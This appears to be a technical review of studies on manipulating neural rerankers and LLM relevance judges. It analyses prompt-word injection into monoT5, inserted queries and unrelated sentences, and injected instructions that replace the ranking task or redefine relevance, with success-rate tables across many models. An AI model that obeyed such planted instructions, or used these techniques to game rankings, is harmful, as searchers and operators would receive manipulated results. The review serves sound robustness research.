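E's probability of "yes" rises from 0.27 to 0.90. C and D keep their scores of 0.88 and 0.73, but each loses a place.

Ties aside, the number of places a document gains is the number of rivals whose margins lie between its old margin $m_i$ and its new one:

$$\text{places gained} = \#\{\,j : m_i < m_j < m_i + \delta\,\}$$

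Here $\delta$ is the shift. The gain therefore depends on how closely the rivals are packed as well as on the size of the shift. A shift of 1.9 would have left E in last place. But in a list of 1,000 candidates, hundreds of plainly irrelevant documents may have almost the same margin. If 600 of them are spread evenly between −6 and −5, a shift of 0.1 moves a document past about 60 rivals, while its probability of "yes" rises from perhaps 0.0025 to 0.0027. When a study reports only ranks, a big jump can therefore come from a tiny change in the model's answer.

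### The monoT5 experiments

Prompt-word injection adds words from the prompt template or its label tokens to a document. Parry and colleagues were the first to test it on rerankers. They mainly tested monoT5, using four sizes of up to 3 billion parameters to rerank BM25's top 1,000 passages for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries. They altered one passage at a time and compared its rank before and after.

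The added text was of four kinds:

- words from the template and the labels, alone or combined
- control words, which have no connection with relevance but take up the same number of tokens
- loose synonyms of "relevant"
- longer words that contain "relevant", including "irrelevant", which might slip past a simple filter.

Each text appeared one to five times at the start of the passage, at the end or at a random point, which makes 15 combinations per text.

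The study has two main measures. The success rate is the share of query-document pairs in which the doctored passage ranks higher than the original did. Mean rank change is the average number of places gained:

$$\text{MRC} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(q,d) \in P} \big(\text{rank}(q,d) - \text{rank}(q,d')\big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs and $d'$ is the doctored version of $d$, so a positive value means that passages rose on average. Whoever writes the page needs neither the query nor the model's weights.

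The table gives the mean rank change on the 2019 queries. The "field label" is the word and colon at the end of monoT5's template, just before the answer.

| Added text | Small | Base | Large | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true" | +1.0 | −9.1 | −3.7 | +0.8 |
| "false" | +1.3 | −0.8 | +6.7 | +2.1 |
| Field label | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| Field label, then "true" | +5.4 | +31.1 | +4.7 | −5.1 |
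| Field label, then "false" | +4.2 | +47.4 | +9.0 | −3.1 |
| Field label, then an arbitrary word | +2.5 | +32.0 | −5.7 | +15.1 |
| Control word with a colon | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| Control word with a colon, then an arbitrary word | +11.4 | +31.0 | +8.6 | +62.1 |

Each figure appears to be the best of the 15 combinations for that text and model, so the table shows what an author can achieve with a good placement, and one who has to guess would do worse.

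Repeating the field label at the start of passages raised them by an average of 64 places on monoT5-base for the 2019 queries, and 78% of them rose. For the 2020 queries, the average gain was 51 places. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the repeated label lowered passages by an average of 4 places in 2019 and had almost no average effect in 2020.

Parry and colleagues found that larger models can also be affected. On the 3-billion-parameter model, a control text raised passages by 62 places, and by 69 on the 2020 queries. One synonym raised them by 42 and 50 places respectively. The largest effect also came from a control text, which raised passages by 112 places on the smallest model, with 87% of them rising. Parry and colleagues state in their conclusion that the attacks succeeded in more than 78% of cases, but that figure is for the field label on one model. Across all texts and models,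 the success rate ranged from 21% to 87%.

### How much a gain of 64 places is worth

In a list of 1,000, a gain of 64 places moves a typical passage from about 500th to about 436th, still too low for searchers to see. Parry and colleagues also found that passages in the top 200 moved much less, both up and down, than those between 500th and 700th. They suggest that extra words make little difference to a passage the model already considers relevant. The spacing of the margins could produce the same pattern, since the same shift moves a passage past fewer others where scores are far apart, and a passage in fifth place can't gain more than four places. The study reports only ranks, not margins, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The table is also a poor guide to which model's *scores* are most easily changed, because a model that gives hundreds of passages nearly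 the same score will look more vulnerable than one that spreads them out.

The mean also hides a lot of variation between passages. On the 2020 queries with the largest model, adding "true" raised passages by 5.5 places on average although only 46% of them rose, so a minority of large gains must have outweighed the rest. Statistical significance is not very informative here because the averages cover tens of thousands of pairs, so even a fall of 0.3 places counts as significant.

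A search operator cares more about the top of the list. To find the limits of the damage, the researchers added text to every non-relevant passage at once, choosing for each passage the text that moved it most. MonoT5's nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries fell from 0.70 to 0.67. It rose to 0.73 when only the relevant passages had the added text. On the 2020 queries, the scores in these two cases differed by 0.08.

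A loss of 0.03 seems modest for an attack on every irrelevant passage in the list. One would expect a loss of that size if most of them moved from one middle position to another. The paper compares the 0.08 with BERT's improvement to search, about 0.08 in MRR, but this makes the effect look bigger than it is. The two numbers use different measures, and the 0.08 is the difference between two opposite scenarios, neither of which is likely. A single page just outside the top ten might still use such text to get in, but the study doesn't give the share of passages that did so.

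### Does the model avoid contradicting a verdict?

Parry and colleagues began with a plausible explanation for why prompt words might work. Language models tend not to contradict what is already in their text, so a passage that contains a favourable verdict may pre-empt the model's own. The results for their flea-remedy advert fit this explanation well. Adding the field label and the positive label raised the advert's probability of relevance from 0.11 to 0.25, and repeating the positive label alone raised it from 0.11 to 0.46. The margin rose by about 1.0 and 1.9 respectively.

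The TREC results don't fit the idea that the inserted word acts as a verdict, which would mean that "true" helps a passage and "false" hurts it. As single words, "false" did better than "true" in all eight comparisons (four models and two sets of queries). After the field label, "false" did better in six of the eight. The paper's text says it did better in every case, but "true" was slightly ahead on the smallest model for both sets of queries. On monoT5-base, "true" lowered passages by 9 places even in its best placement, so its success in the advert was unusual. "Irrelevant" should be about as damaging as any word, but it raised passages by 31 places on the same model.

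A more controlled test keeps the field label and changes only the word after it. On monoT5-base, adding the label and "true" raised passages by 31 places on the 2019 queries and 18 on the 2020 queries, while adding the label and an arbitrary word raised them by 32 and 34. The favourable verdict was no more effective than the arbitrary word, and perhaps less. The smallest and the large model did rank passages higher with "true" than with the arbitrary word, but by no more than about 10 places.

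The position of the words also counts against the explanation. A false verdict at the end of the passage is closest to the point where the model answers, but monoT5 generally ranked passages lower when words were added at the end and higher when they were added at the start. The exceptions were mostly small gains. Parry and colleagues accept that the results for "false" contradict the idea that words at the end pre-empt the verdict.

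In hindsight, there was reason to doubt that "true" or "false" in a passage would affect monoT5's output. The fully trained model did as well with "apple" and "orange" as its labels as it did with "true" and "false", and its training would have done little to connect those words in a passage with the label it had to give.

The cause of the gains is less clear, but format may be part of it. The two arbitrary words, used alone, moved passages by less than 7 places on every model in 2019, while the control word with a colon moved them by 112 and 57 on the two smallest models. A word followed by a colon looks like a heading or a field in a form, and the model may associate that layout with passages that answer questions. This is a guess, because the published results don't include the control word without its colon or the colon alone. It also doesn't explain why the same text had almost no effect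 on the large model.

The effect tended to grow with the number of copies, and many of the largest gains came with five, the most the researchers tried. They compare this to old-fashioned keyword stuffing. The similarity is surprising because the model doesn't count words, and more so because the repeated words have nothing to do with the query.

If arbitrary words can work as well as words from the template, keeping the template secret gives less protection than it seems to. Parry and colleagues' controls suggest that an attacker could succeed without knowing the prompt, at least against monoT5, although they list that knowledge among the things an attacker needs. A filter that looks for the prompt's words would also miss documents that use arbitrary words instead.

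### Rewrites by a language model

Prompt words are less conspicuous when another language model works them into ordinary sentences than when they are simply repeated. Parry and colleagues tried this with Alpaca, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Without being given the query, each model either paraphrased the whole passage or wrote a one-sentence summary to put in front of it. The ChatGPT rewrites cost less than 5 euros in total.

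The gains were small, from about zero to 3.3 places, and only 44% to 56% of passages rose. Alpaca's summaries were the most consistent, with significant gains on all four sizes of monoT5. These results seem to cover only the top 100 passages, so a rise of three places is a bigger change than it would be in a list of 1,000. The rewrites may still be weaker than repetition, but the two sets of figures can't be compared fairly.

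The prompt words also may not have caused the gains. The summaries raised passages in BM25's ranking too, by 3 to 4 places on the 2019 queries, and prompt words that aren't in the query don't raise a BM25 score. The BM25 gains more likely came from the summaries repeating the passage's main terms, some of which match the query. The same could be true of monoT5's gains. A rewrite without the prompt words would have shown whether those words mattered, but the paper doesn't report one.

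### Rerankers without a worded prompt

Parry and colleagues also tested the same doctored passages on models whose input contains no prompt words. Electra, a relative of BERT, reads the query and the passage together but separates them with a special marker instead of words. On the 2019 queries, the field label raised passages by 7 places with Electra, compared with 64 on monoT5-base. Three of the synonyms raised passages by 26 to 30 places with Electra, and at least 75% of passages rose. On monoT5-base, only one of these three synonyms raised passages, by 11 places, and the other two lowered them. The control word that did so well on the smaller monoT5 models lowered passages by 2 places with Electra.

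Electra has the same weakness, but most of the words that exploit it in the original model don't work on Electra. Electra has no instructions, so it can't be confusing the added words with them. It may have learned that such words tend to occur in useful passages. The best position for the added words also changes, since the models based on BERT generally responded more to words at the end.

ColBERT and TAS-B encode the query and the passage separately and then compare them. The field label gained about 5 places with each model. ColBERT looks for the best match in the passage for each query word, so it can ignore most passage words that match nothing.

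None of the altered passages rose in BM25's ranking, because the added words only made them longer, and BM25 penalises length. In 2019, one added word typically lowered a passage by 22 places, and two words lowered it by 41. BM25's nDCG@10 stayed at 0.48 in both the best and worst cases. Adding words from the query, however, can raise a passage's BM25 rank.

### Newer rerankers

No published study appears to have repeated this test on the rerankers of 2025 and 2026. Several come close:

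- Tamber and Lin cite the monoT5 result and tested two sizes of the same model, but with query terms and unrelated sentences.
- Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested relevance judges built on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. They added query phrases and instructions in eight languages.
- *Someone Hid It* (2026) does use text that is independent of the query. However, the text comes from an optimisation process and its targets are first-stage retrieval models.
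- *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) follows injected text through a whole search system, with a listwise reranker and mostly with instructions.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* found that encoder-decoder models resist injected instructions well. MonoT5 has that architecture but still moved passages by dozens of places when they repeated a word from the prompt, so resistance to one kind of injected content poorly predicts resistance to another.

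The closest evidence on current models comes from product search. In *E-GEO* (2025), keyword stuffing lowered a product's position with all five reranking models, by an average of 1.3 places (DeepSeek) to 3.4 places (Claude). Perhaps large general models treat obvious repetition as a sign of spam. But keyword stuffing includes much more than repeating words from the prompt, and a small reranker fine-tuned on one template may not penalize repetition in the same way.

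Repeating the test would take few resources. Gaggle is a good candidate because it shares nearly all of monoT5's template but not its architecture, and Qwen3-Reranker would allow a comparison across model sizes. The new test should report the shift in margin as well as the change in rank, use a realistic list of 100 candidates, and count how many doctored passages reach the top ten. It also needs matched control words, because without them the 64-place gain on monoT5-base would have looked like proof that the model was responding to words from its own prompt.

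## Documents with inserted query terms or unrelated sentences

An author who can guess what people search for can insert text that is more effective than words from a prompt. The author can put the query into a page about something else, so that a useless page scores as if it answered the query. The author can also add an unrelated sentence, such as an advert, to a page that does answer the query, and the sentence then appears wherever the page ranks. If the first method works, the model has clearly made a mistake. The second is harder to judge because the original page was relevant and the altered page may still be.

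### Eleven models and three kinds of passage

Tamber and Lin tested both methods on the 97 TREC queries from 2019 and 2020. They used four pointwise rerankers: MiniLM, a small relative of BERT with 33 million parameters; monoT5-base, with 220 million; monoT5-large, with 770 million; and RankT5-base, which also builds on T5 but was trained with a different loss. They also tested two relevance judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and five embedding models of the kind used for first-stage retrieval.

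The passages to be altered were of three types:

- **Random:** a passage drawn from MS MARCO, which almost never has anything to do with the query.
- **Scrambled:** a string of words drawn at random from MS MARCO, as long as a random passage but meaningless.
- **Relevant:** the passage that the model under test scored highest for the query or, in a separate test, one that GPT-4o wrote to order.

Random and scrambled passages received either the whole query (query injection) or the query without words such as "the" and "of" (keyword injection). Relevant passages received an unrelated sentence from MS MARCO (sentence injection). The inserted text appeared at the start, in the middle or at the end, and some passages had two or three copies of the query or two different sentences. With five passages or sentences per query, each setting had 485 trials.

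To test the rerankers, Tamber and Lin put the altered passage among BM25's top 100 and recorded how often it ranked first or in the top five. This setup assumes that the passage gets past first-stage retrieval. To test the judges, they counted how often the passage received the top grade of 3, or at least a 2.

### A useless passage that contains the query

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the altered passage ranked first and, after the slash, in the top five. All insertions are at the start of the passage.

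| Reranker | Random passage, query once | Random passage, query three times | Random passage, key terms three times | Scrambled passage, query three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 13.4 / 37.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 |
| monoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 19.8 / 42.5 | 32.8 / 65.6 |
| monoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 13.0 / 31.8 | 39.0 / 72.8 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 15.3 / 34.6 | 23.3 / 51.8 |

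On the two monoT5 models, adding three copies of the query to a useless passage moved it to first place in 27% to 39% of trials, and into the top five in more than half. These effects matter far more to a searcher than those of prompt words, which left most passages too far down the list to be seen.

The effect of an inserted query depends on its position as well as on how often it is repeated. With monoT5-base, inserting the query once at the start of a random passage ranked that passage first in 7.6% of trials, compared with 3.7% for the middle and none for the end. One possible reason is that many web pages state a question as a heading and then answer it, so a passage that opens with the query resembles one of these pages. This doesn't explain the results for RankT5, where inserting the query in the middle worked best (4.5%, against 1.9% at the start).

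The larger monoT5 was no less vulnerable to inserted queries overall. It was slightly less vulnerable than the smaller model when the query was inserted in random passages, but more vulnerable when the passages were scrambled. On three of the four rerankers, scrambled text was easier to promote than real prose, perhaps because it has no topic of its own to weaken the match with the query.

Success also depends heavily on the collection. With one copy of the query at the start of a random passage, monoT5-large ranked the passage first in 4.2% of trials on the TREC 2019 queries, but in 50.8% on NFCorpus (medical questions), 74.6% on FiQA (financial questions), 85.2% on SciFact and 98.9% on Climate-FEVER. Tamber and Lin point out that the queries in the last two are claims, not questions. A passage that contains a claim asserts it, although it offers no evidence. This can't explain the high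 rate on FiQA, whose queries are questions. The number of good competing passages may also matter, since a TREC query usually has many and a FiQA question only a few. On TREC-COVID, where relevant papers are plentiful, the rate was 14.8%.

The relevance judges behaved very differently. In the main comparison, GPT-4o gave a random or scrambled passage containing the query a grade of 2 or 3 in one of 4,850 trials. Llama 3.1 did so in less than 5% of trials in every setting. Its one large failure was on scrambled text with key terms at the end, which it graded 2 or higher in 22.3% of trials.

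### Why an earlier study found judges easier to fool

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI with three prompts. Some of the test passages were 100 random words with a query inserted, one passage for each of 53 queries. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt gave the top grade to about 26% of these, or about 14 passages.

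The difference in models can explain the contrast with GPT-4o's near-perfect record, but the wording of the prompt can't, because Tamber and Lin copied that simplest prompt. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different systems. Alaofi and colleagues also found GPT-4o highly resilient, especially to random words, so the two studies largely agree on the one model they both tested.

The prompt did matter in the earlier study, where GPT-4 made fewer of these errors when it had to explain its grade or consider how useful the passage would be for a report. The simplest prompt agreed well with human assessors on ordinary passages, so an operator who chose a prompt by this agreement (κ) could pick the one most prone to these errors. Across all 27 combinations of model and prompt, higher κ went with smaller errors on stuffed passages, but the correlation was −0.68, so there were many exceptions.

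The studies also differ in their choice of passages. Besides random words, Alaofi and colleagues used real passages that search systems had returned for the query but both the human assessors and the model had judged non-relevant. For most models, adding the query to these passages caused larger errors than adding it to random words, probably because the passages were already close to the topic. With GPT-4 and the simplest prompt, most of the wrong grades were 1s. Tamber and Lin's success measures ignore a rise from 0 to 1, but the mean absolute error reported by Alaofi and colleagues includes it. Such a rise would also affect a reranker that sorts by expected grade, since a document at 1 goes above every document at 0.

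Tamber and Lin's appendix supports the idea that query terms work best on passages that are already partly relevant. They put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had graded 2. GPT-4o raised 46.0% of them to 3, although the query adds no information, and lowered about 6%. MonoT5-large moved 71.1% of passages from fifth place to first after the same change. GPT-4o therefore resists query injection on off-topic pages but not on pages that nearly answer the question, which are the pages a commercial author is most likely to own.

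Unaltered passages can also benefit from containing query words. On average, those that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. Alaofi and colleagues add that matching words influence human assessors too.

### A good passage with an unrelated sentence

Sentence injection reverses the pattern, and GPT-4o is among the most affected models. The table shows the results of adding one random sentence to a relevant passage. For rerankers, the figures are again the percentages of trials in which the passage ranked first and in the top five. For the two judges, they are the percentages in which it received a grade of 3 and a grade of at least 2.

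| Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.4 / 62.5 | 4.9 / 84.1 | 6.8 / 92.6 |
| monoT5-base | 0.4 / 57.3 | 4.7 / 84.7 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
| monoT5-large | 0.0 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 77.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
| RankT5-base | 7.2 / 74.4 | 4.9 / 85.4 | 14.2 / 97.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 / 59.5 | 25.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.2 / 97.9 | 31.7 / 94.6 | 30.6 / 96.1 |

The two numbers for a reranker measure whether the altered passage ranks first and whether it reaches the top five. The altered passage is added to a list that still contains the clean original, which the model had ranked first. It therefore has to outscore the original to rank first, but only has to keep most of the original's score to reach the top five.

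By the first measure, rerankers are usually sensitive to the extra sentence. Placing it at the start of a passage almost always lowers the passage's monoT5 score, and in 43% of trials pushes the passage out of monoT5-base's top five. Placing it at the end does little harm and sometimes helps. *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* (2024) similarly found that non-relevant text hurt less when it came after the most important part of the passage, and that appending it produced a small average gain in rank with monoT5.

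GPT-4o gave the highest relevance ratings when the unrelated sentence came first, the opposite of the rerankers' pattern. A sentence at the end of the passage may affect GPT-4o's rating more because the prompt places the passage just before the final instruction, but nobody has tested this guess.

Adding a second unrelated sentence cut monoT5-base's top-five rate from 57.3% to 34.8%, as one would hope, but GPT-4o's rate of top grades rose from 53.2% to 55.7%. The increase, which Tamber and Lin call counterintuitive, was about 12 trials out of 485 and could be chance. The lack of a drop matters more than the small rise, because the two unrelated sentences make up over a third of an average MS MARCO passage after insertion.

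### Is the altered passage still relevant?

One could argue that a model is right to give a high grade to a passage that answers the query but also contains unrelated sentences. For example, a passage that says how long fleas live is still relevant to someone asking that question, even if it also mentions mortgage rates.

TREC's definitions partly support this reply. Craswell and colleagues reserve grade 3 for a passage "dedicated to the query", while grade 2 allows for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". A passage with a stray sentence therefore fits grade 2 reasonably well, so GPT-4o's 97.9% for grades of 2 or more is mostly correct behaviour and little evidence of vulnerability. The 53.2% for grade 3 is more worrying. If the originals all had a 3, as their selection suggests, GPT-4o lowered the grade to 2 in 44.7% of trials, as the definitions require, and failed to lower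 it in 53.2%.

Even that failure is debatable. One extra sentence is about a fifth of an average passage, which is hardly enough to hide the answer. Tamber and Lin didn't ask human assessors to grade the altered passages, so nobody knows how many a person would also have given a 3. The judgment also depends on the scale, since TREC's separate scale for whole documents doesn't mention extraneous information. Its top grade is for a document dedicated to the query and worthy of being a top result, which arguably excludes a page with a planted advert but not one with a harmless digression.

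Using the passage scale strictly is consistent with current practice. The judge prompt in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) keeps the same four definitions and includes the fact that only 6% of passages in past TREC pools received a 3. Because so few passages earn this top grade, an altered passage that receives it gains a real advantage.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested the opposite case by putting a true answer that used none of the query's terms at the start of a non-relevant passage. Most of the four models gave these passages a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. The researchers interpreted this as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words. By TREC's definitions, though, an answer surrounded by unrelated text deserves a 2, so only the 1s are clearly too low.

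Checking whether the altered passage outscores the clean original is a better test of error because it doesn't require agreement about relevance grades. Adding a sentence about mortgages to a passage about fleas can't make it more relevant, whatever grade the passage deserves. By this test, monoT5-base was wrong in 16.7% of trials with the inserted sentence at the end and in 0.4% with it at the start. However, the test counts any increase as an error, and a rise of 0.001 in the margin will rarely change a ranking.

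The test that matters in practice depends on who owns the page. Someone who copies a good answer from another site and adds an advert has to outscore the original to appear above it. If the owner of the top result adds an advert, a grade of 2 or a place in the top five is enough, and the page can achieve that even when the model judges relevance correctly. A relevance score alone can't stop such a page, because it measures the answer and the searcher objects to the advert.

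### Hateful sentences and passages written by a model

Tamber and Lin also inserted sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech, and compared them with random sentences of similar length. The rerankers didn't penalise the hateful sentences. MonoT5-base kept 68.0% of the passages containing them in its top five, against 64.7% with random sentences, and RankT5 kept 90.3% against 81.0%. GPT-4o was stricter, giving the top grade in 41.4% of trials instead of 63.1%, but it still gave at least a 2 in 96.0%. This is not very surprising, since the prompt is about relevance and doesn't mention harm.

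An author can insert unrelated text into a generated passage instead of altering a page that already ranks highly. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write a passage of about 100 words for each query, then added a random sentence at the start. These passages ranked first in 35.5% of trials on monoT5-base and 54.2% on RankT5, compared with 0.4% and 7.2% for altered MS MARCO passages.

Much of that gap probably comes from the experimental design. An altered MS MARCO passage had to outrank its own clean original, but the clean version of a generated passage was apparently not in the list, so the altered one only had to outrank passages written by people. Without results for clean generated passages, we can't tell how much the unrelated sentence hurt their ranking. Still, a machine-written answer can be good enough to rank first even when it contains an unrelated message.

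The judges' grades are easier to compare because they don't depend on the other passages. GPT-4o gave the top grade, 3, to 93.0% of altered passages of about 50 words and to all of those of about 200. A 3 is easier to justify for a 200-word passage, where one sentence is a small part of the text. It is harder to justify at 50 words, where the share of unrelated text is about the same as in the MS MARCO passages, which received a 3 in 53.2% of trials. GPT-4o may give higher grades to complete, well-organised answers, or to text in its own style. Llama 3.1 gave at least a 2 to about 95% of the generated passages, but gave a 3 to at most 1% of those with 50 or 100 words.

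### Results on newer models

Inserted query terms still raise the grades that some newer judges give. Yu and colleagues put the bare query at the start of passages that both human assessors and the model had graded non-relevant. Gemma 3 4B then gave most of them the top grade, while Qwen3 8B and the older Mistral 7B were relatively robust. A neutral sentence listing the query's terms also raised many grades, but Qwen3 still graded most of these passages 0. Even without insertions, Gemma graded 62% of TREC 2019 passages higher than the human assessors did, compared with 47% for Qwen3.

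Larger open models showed moderate effects. Vo and colleagues measured how often a judge overestimated the relevance of TREC 2022 passages. Adding the query in English raised the rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Translated queries also raised it, with Vietnamese having the largest effect on GPT-OSS-20B (31%), so a page can benefit from containing the query in a language the searcher didn't use. The paper's text gives lower rates for unaltered passages (19% and 23%) than its table, which would make all these increases three points larger.

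There is less evidence on newer rerankers. *From Association to Causation* (2026) tested eight topics, each with one document that answered the query and two that only repeated its key terms. A supervised reranker with 568 million parameters gave the keyword-stuffed documents an average rank of 2.06 and the answer an average rank of 2.63. The stuffed documents would have averaged 1.5 if they had always taken the top two places. Eight topics are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate, but the result shows that even a supervised reranker can rank keyword-stuffed documents above the answer.

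Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained a pointwise reranker from Qwen3-0.6B and inserted the query into every passage that TREC's assessors had graded 0. The altered passage ranked first in 3.08% of trials. This figure is for a single copy of the query and averages over positions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 29.3% for monoT5-base. Averaging the earlier single-copy results for random passages in the same way gives 3.8% for monoT5-base and between 2.3% and 7.0% for the other rerankers. The newer model is therefore not clearly better, although half-relevant competing passages and a different set of candidates make the comparison rough.

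For sentence injection, Tamber and colleagues altered every passage with a human grade of 3 and counted any increase over the clean original's score as a success. The success rate was 21.1%, higher than any reranker's in the earlier table. But the earlier passages were each model's top choice out of 100, and a random change is more likely to lower such a passage's score than to raise it. The new set includes good passages with middling scores, which have more room to rise. For some of the new insertions, a language model also worked the sentence into the text.

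The same paper gives another reason not to rely on model size. In a family of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers instead of search results, sentence injection succeeded more often as the models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

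## Documents that contain instructions to the model

An author can also add text that tells the model how to judge the document. Most of the evidence on instruction injection in search comes from two papers. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) devised two versions of the attack and tried them on eight models. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated those experiments and added more models, more subjects and a larger test of whole rankings.

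Both papers test comparative rerankers. Yin and colleagues explicitly exclude pointwise ones because the attacks are designed to disrupt preferences between documents. Both papers' results therefore apply to pointwise reranking only by inference. There is much less direct evidence, and it comes mainly from relevance judges.

### Why a model may obey a document

Developers train chat models to carry out requests in their input, and nothing in a reranking prompt forces the model to treat the document only as material to judge. Qian and colleagues describe two ways the model can end up following instructions in the document. It may fail to separate the document from the instructions around it (boundary confusion), or it may face two conflicting instructions and drop the operator's (priority confusion). They measured only the model's final choice, so their experiments can't show which kind of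 confusion occurred.

The system, user and assistant labels in chat formats may not help a reranker much in telling the operator's instructions from a document's text. In the template that Li and colleagues give for Qwen3-VL-Reranker, the user message contains both the operator's definition of relevance and the document. The model has learned to take its definition of relevance from that message, and a document can contain text that looks like another definition.

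The two attacks differ in what they change:

- **Task replacement** tells the model to stop judging relevance and do a simpler task, whose correct answer is the doctored document. Qian and colleagues call this decision objective hijacking.
- **Criteria redefinition** leaves the task alone but changes what "relevant" means, so that the doctored document qualifies whatever it contains. They call this decision criteria hijacking.

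Task replacement has to match the answer format specified in the ranking prompt, so the attacker needs to know something about the ranking method. Criteria redefinition doesn't require this knowledge, and Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat.

### Success against comparative rerankers

Both studies used passages from TREC 2019 and 2020, with up to 4,096 trials per setting. The software showed the model two passages (pairwise) or four (setwise and listwise) and recorded its choice. It then added the instruction to a passage the model had not chosen and asked again. An attack succeeded if the model now chose that passage or, in listwise ranking, put it first. Trials with unusable answers didn't count.

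The table gives the success rates that Yin and colleagues measured on the 2019 queries with the instruction at the end of the passage. It omits task replacement in listwise ranking because the original attack text contained an error, and the corrected version isn't comparable with the others.

| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, criteria redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, criteria redefined | Listwise, criteria redefined |
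|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | No valid output |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 36.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
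| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

For the six models from Qwen3-14B upwards, attacks succeeded around 90% of the time or more in every setting except one, where the rate for Gemma-3-27B was 71.0%. Both papers conclude that larger and more capable models are generally more vulnerable. This is clearest for criteria redefinition, perhaps because the model has to understand and apply a new definition. Task replacement, which is simpler, worked on almost every Qwen3 model, including the smallest. Testing a model against only one attack can be misleading. In pairwise ranking, Qwen3-1.7B resisted one attack in 97% of trials, but the other succeeded in nearly all of them.

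In a small test by Qian and colleagues on real web pages, the larger model was less affected by injected instructions, contrary to the main result. For each of ten queries, they took ten pages from Google, had a Llama 3 model rank them in pairs, and added a criteria redefinition to the end of the page it had ranked last. Averaged over 11 ranking prompts, that page moved about 3.5 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.5 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Ten queries are too few to overturn the main result, but full web pages are closer to what a search engine handles than isolated passages are.

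### Position and document length

In Qian and colleagues' tests, criteria redefinition changed Qwen3-32B's pairwise choice in 95.1% of trials when it was at the end of a document and 58.8% when it was at the start, although they describe the attack as equally effective in both positions. Yin and colleagues found nearly the same gap for this model. Position mattered little for most other models in pairwise ranking, but in setwise ranking the attack was usually more effective at the end, often by 10 to 20 percentage points.

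With monoT5, by contrast, an inserted query was most effective at the start of a passage. Decoder-only models may give extra weight to the most recent instruction, which would explain the difference, though neither study tests this directly. If they do, the effect of an inserted instruction would also depend on the prompt template. Qwen3-VL-Reranker's template puts the document last, right before the answer, while many judge prompts repeat the operator's request after the passage.

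Instructions seem to succeed less often in longer documents. Among four BEIR collections, the success rate was highest on DBpedia, whose documents average 50 words, and lower on the argument collection Touché-2020, whose documents average 292. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was even lower on SciFact, where documents average 214 words. Yin and colleagues kept up to 8,000 tokens of each document, whereas a reranker that cuts documents at 512 tokens would remove an instruction at the end of a long page.

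### Doctoring every irrelevant candidate

Changing the model's choice among two or four passages may not change what a searcher sees. Yin and colleagues therefore also took BM25's top 100 documents for the 2019 queries, added the instruction to every document that human assessors had graded 0, and reranked them using setwise comparisons of four documents at a time. BM25 alone scored 0.506.

| Model | Clean nDCG@10 | Task replaced, end | Task replaced, start | Criteria redefined, end | Criteria redefined, start |
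|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.311 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.140 | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.204 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.517 | 0.134 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.243 | 0.232 | 0.229 |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.681 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

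Qwen3-14B fell from 0.746 to 0.140, so an operator under this attack would have done far better to switch the reranker off. Excluding Flan-T5 and Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B's 0.517 was the only score under attack in the study that was higher than BM25's. Larger models lost more points, partly because they started higher. Qwen3-0.6B started at 0.550, so it could not have lost the 0.606 that Qwen3-14B did.

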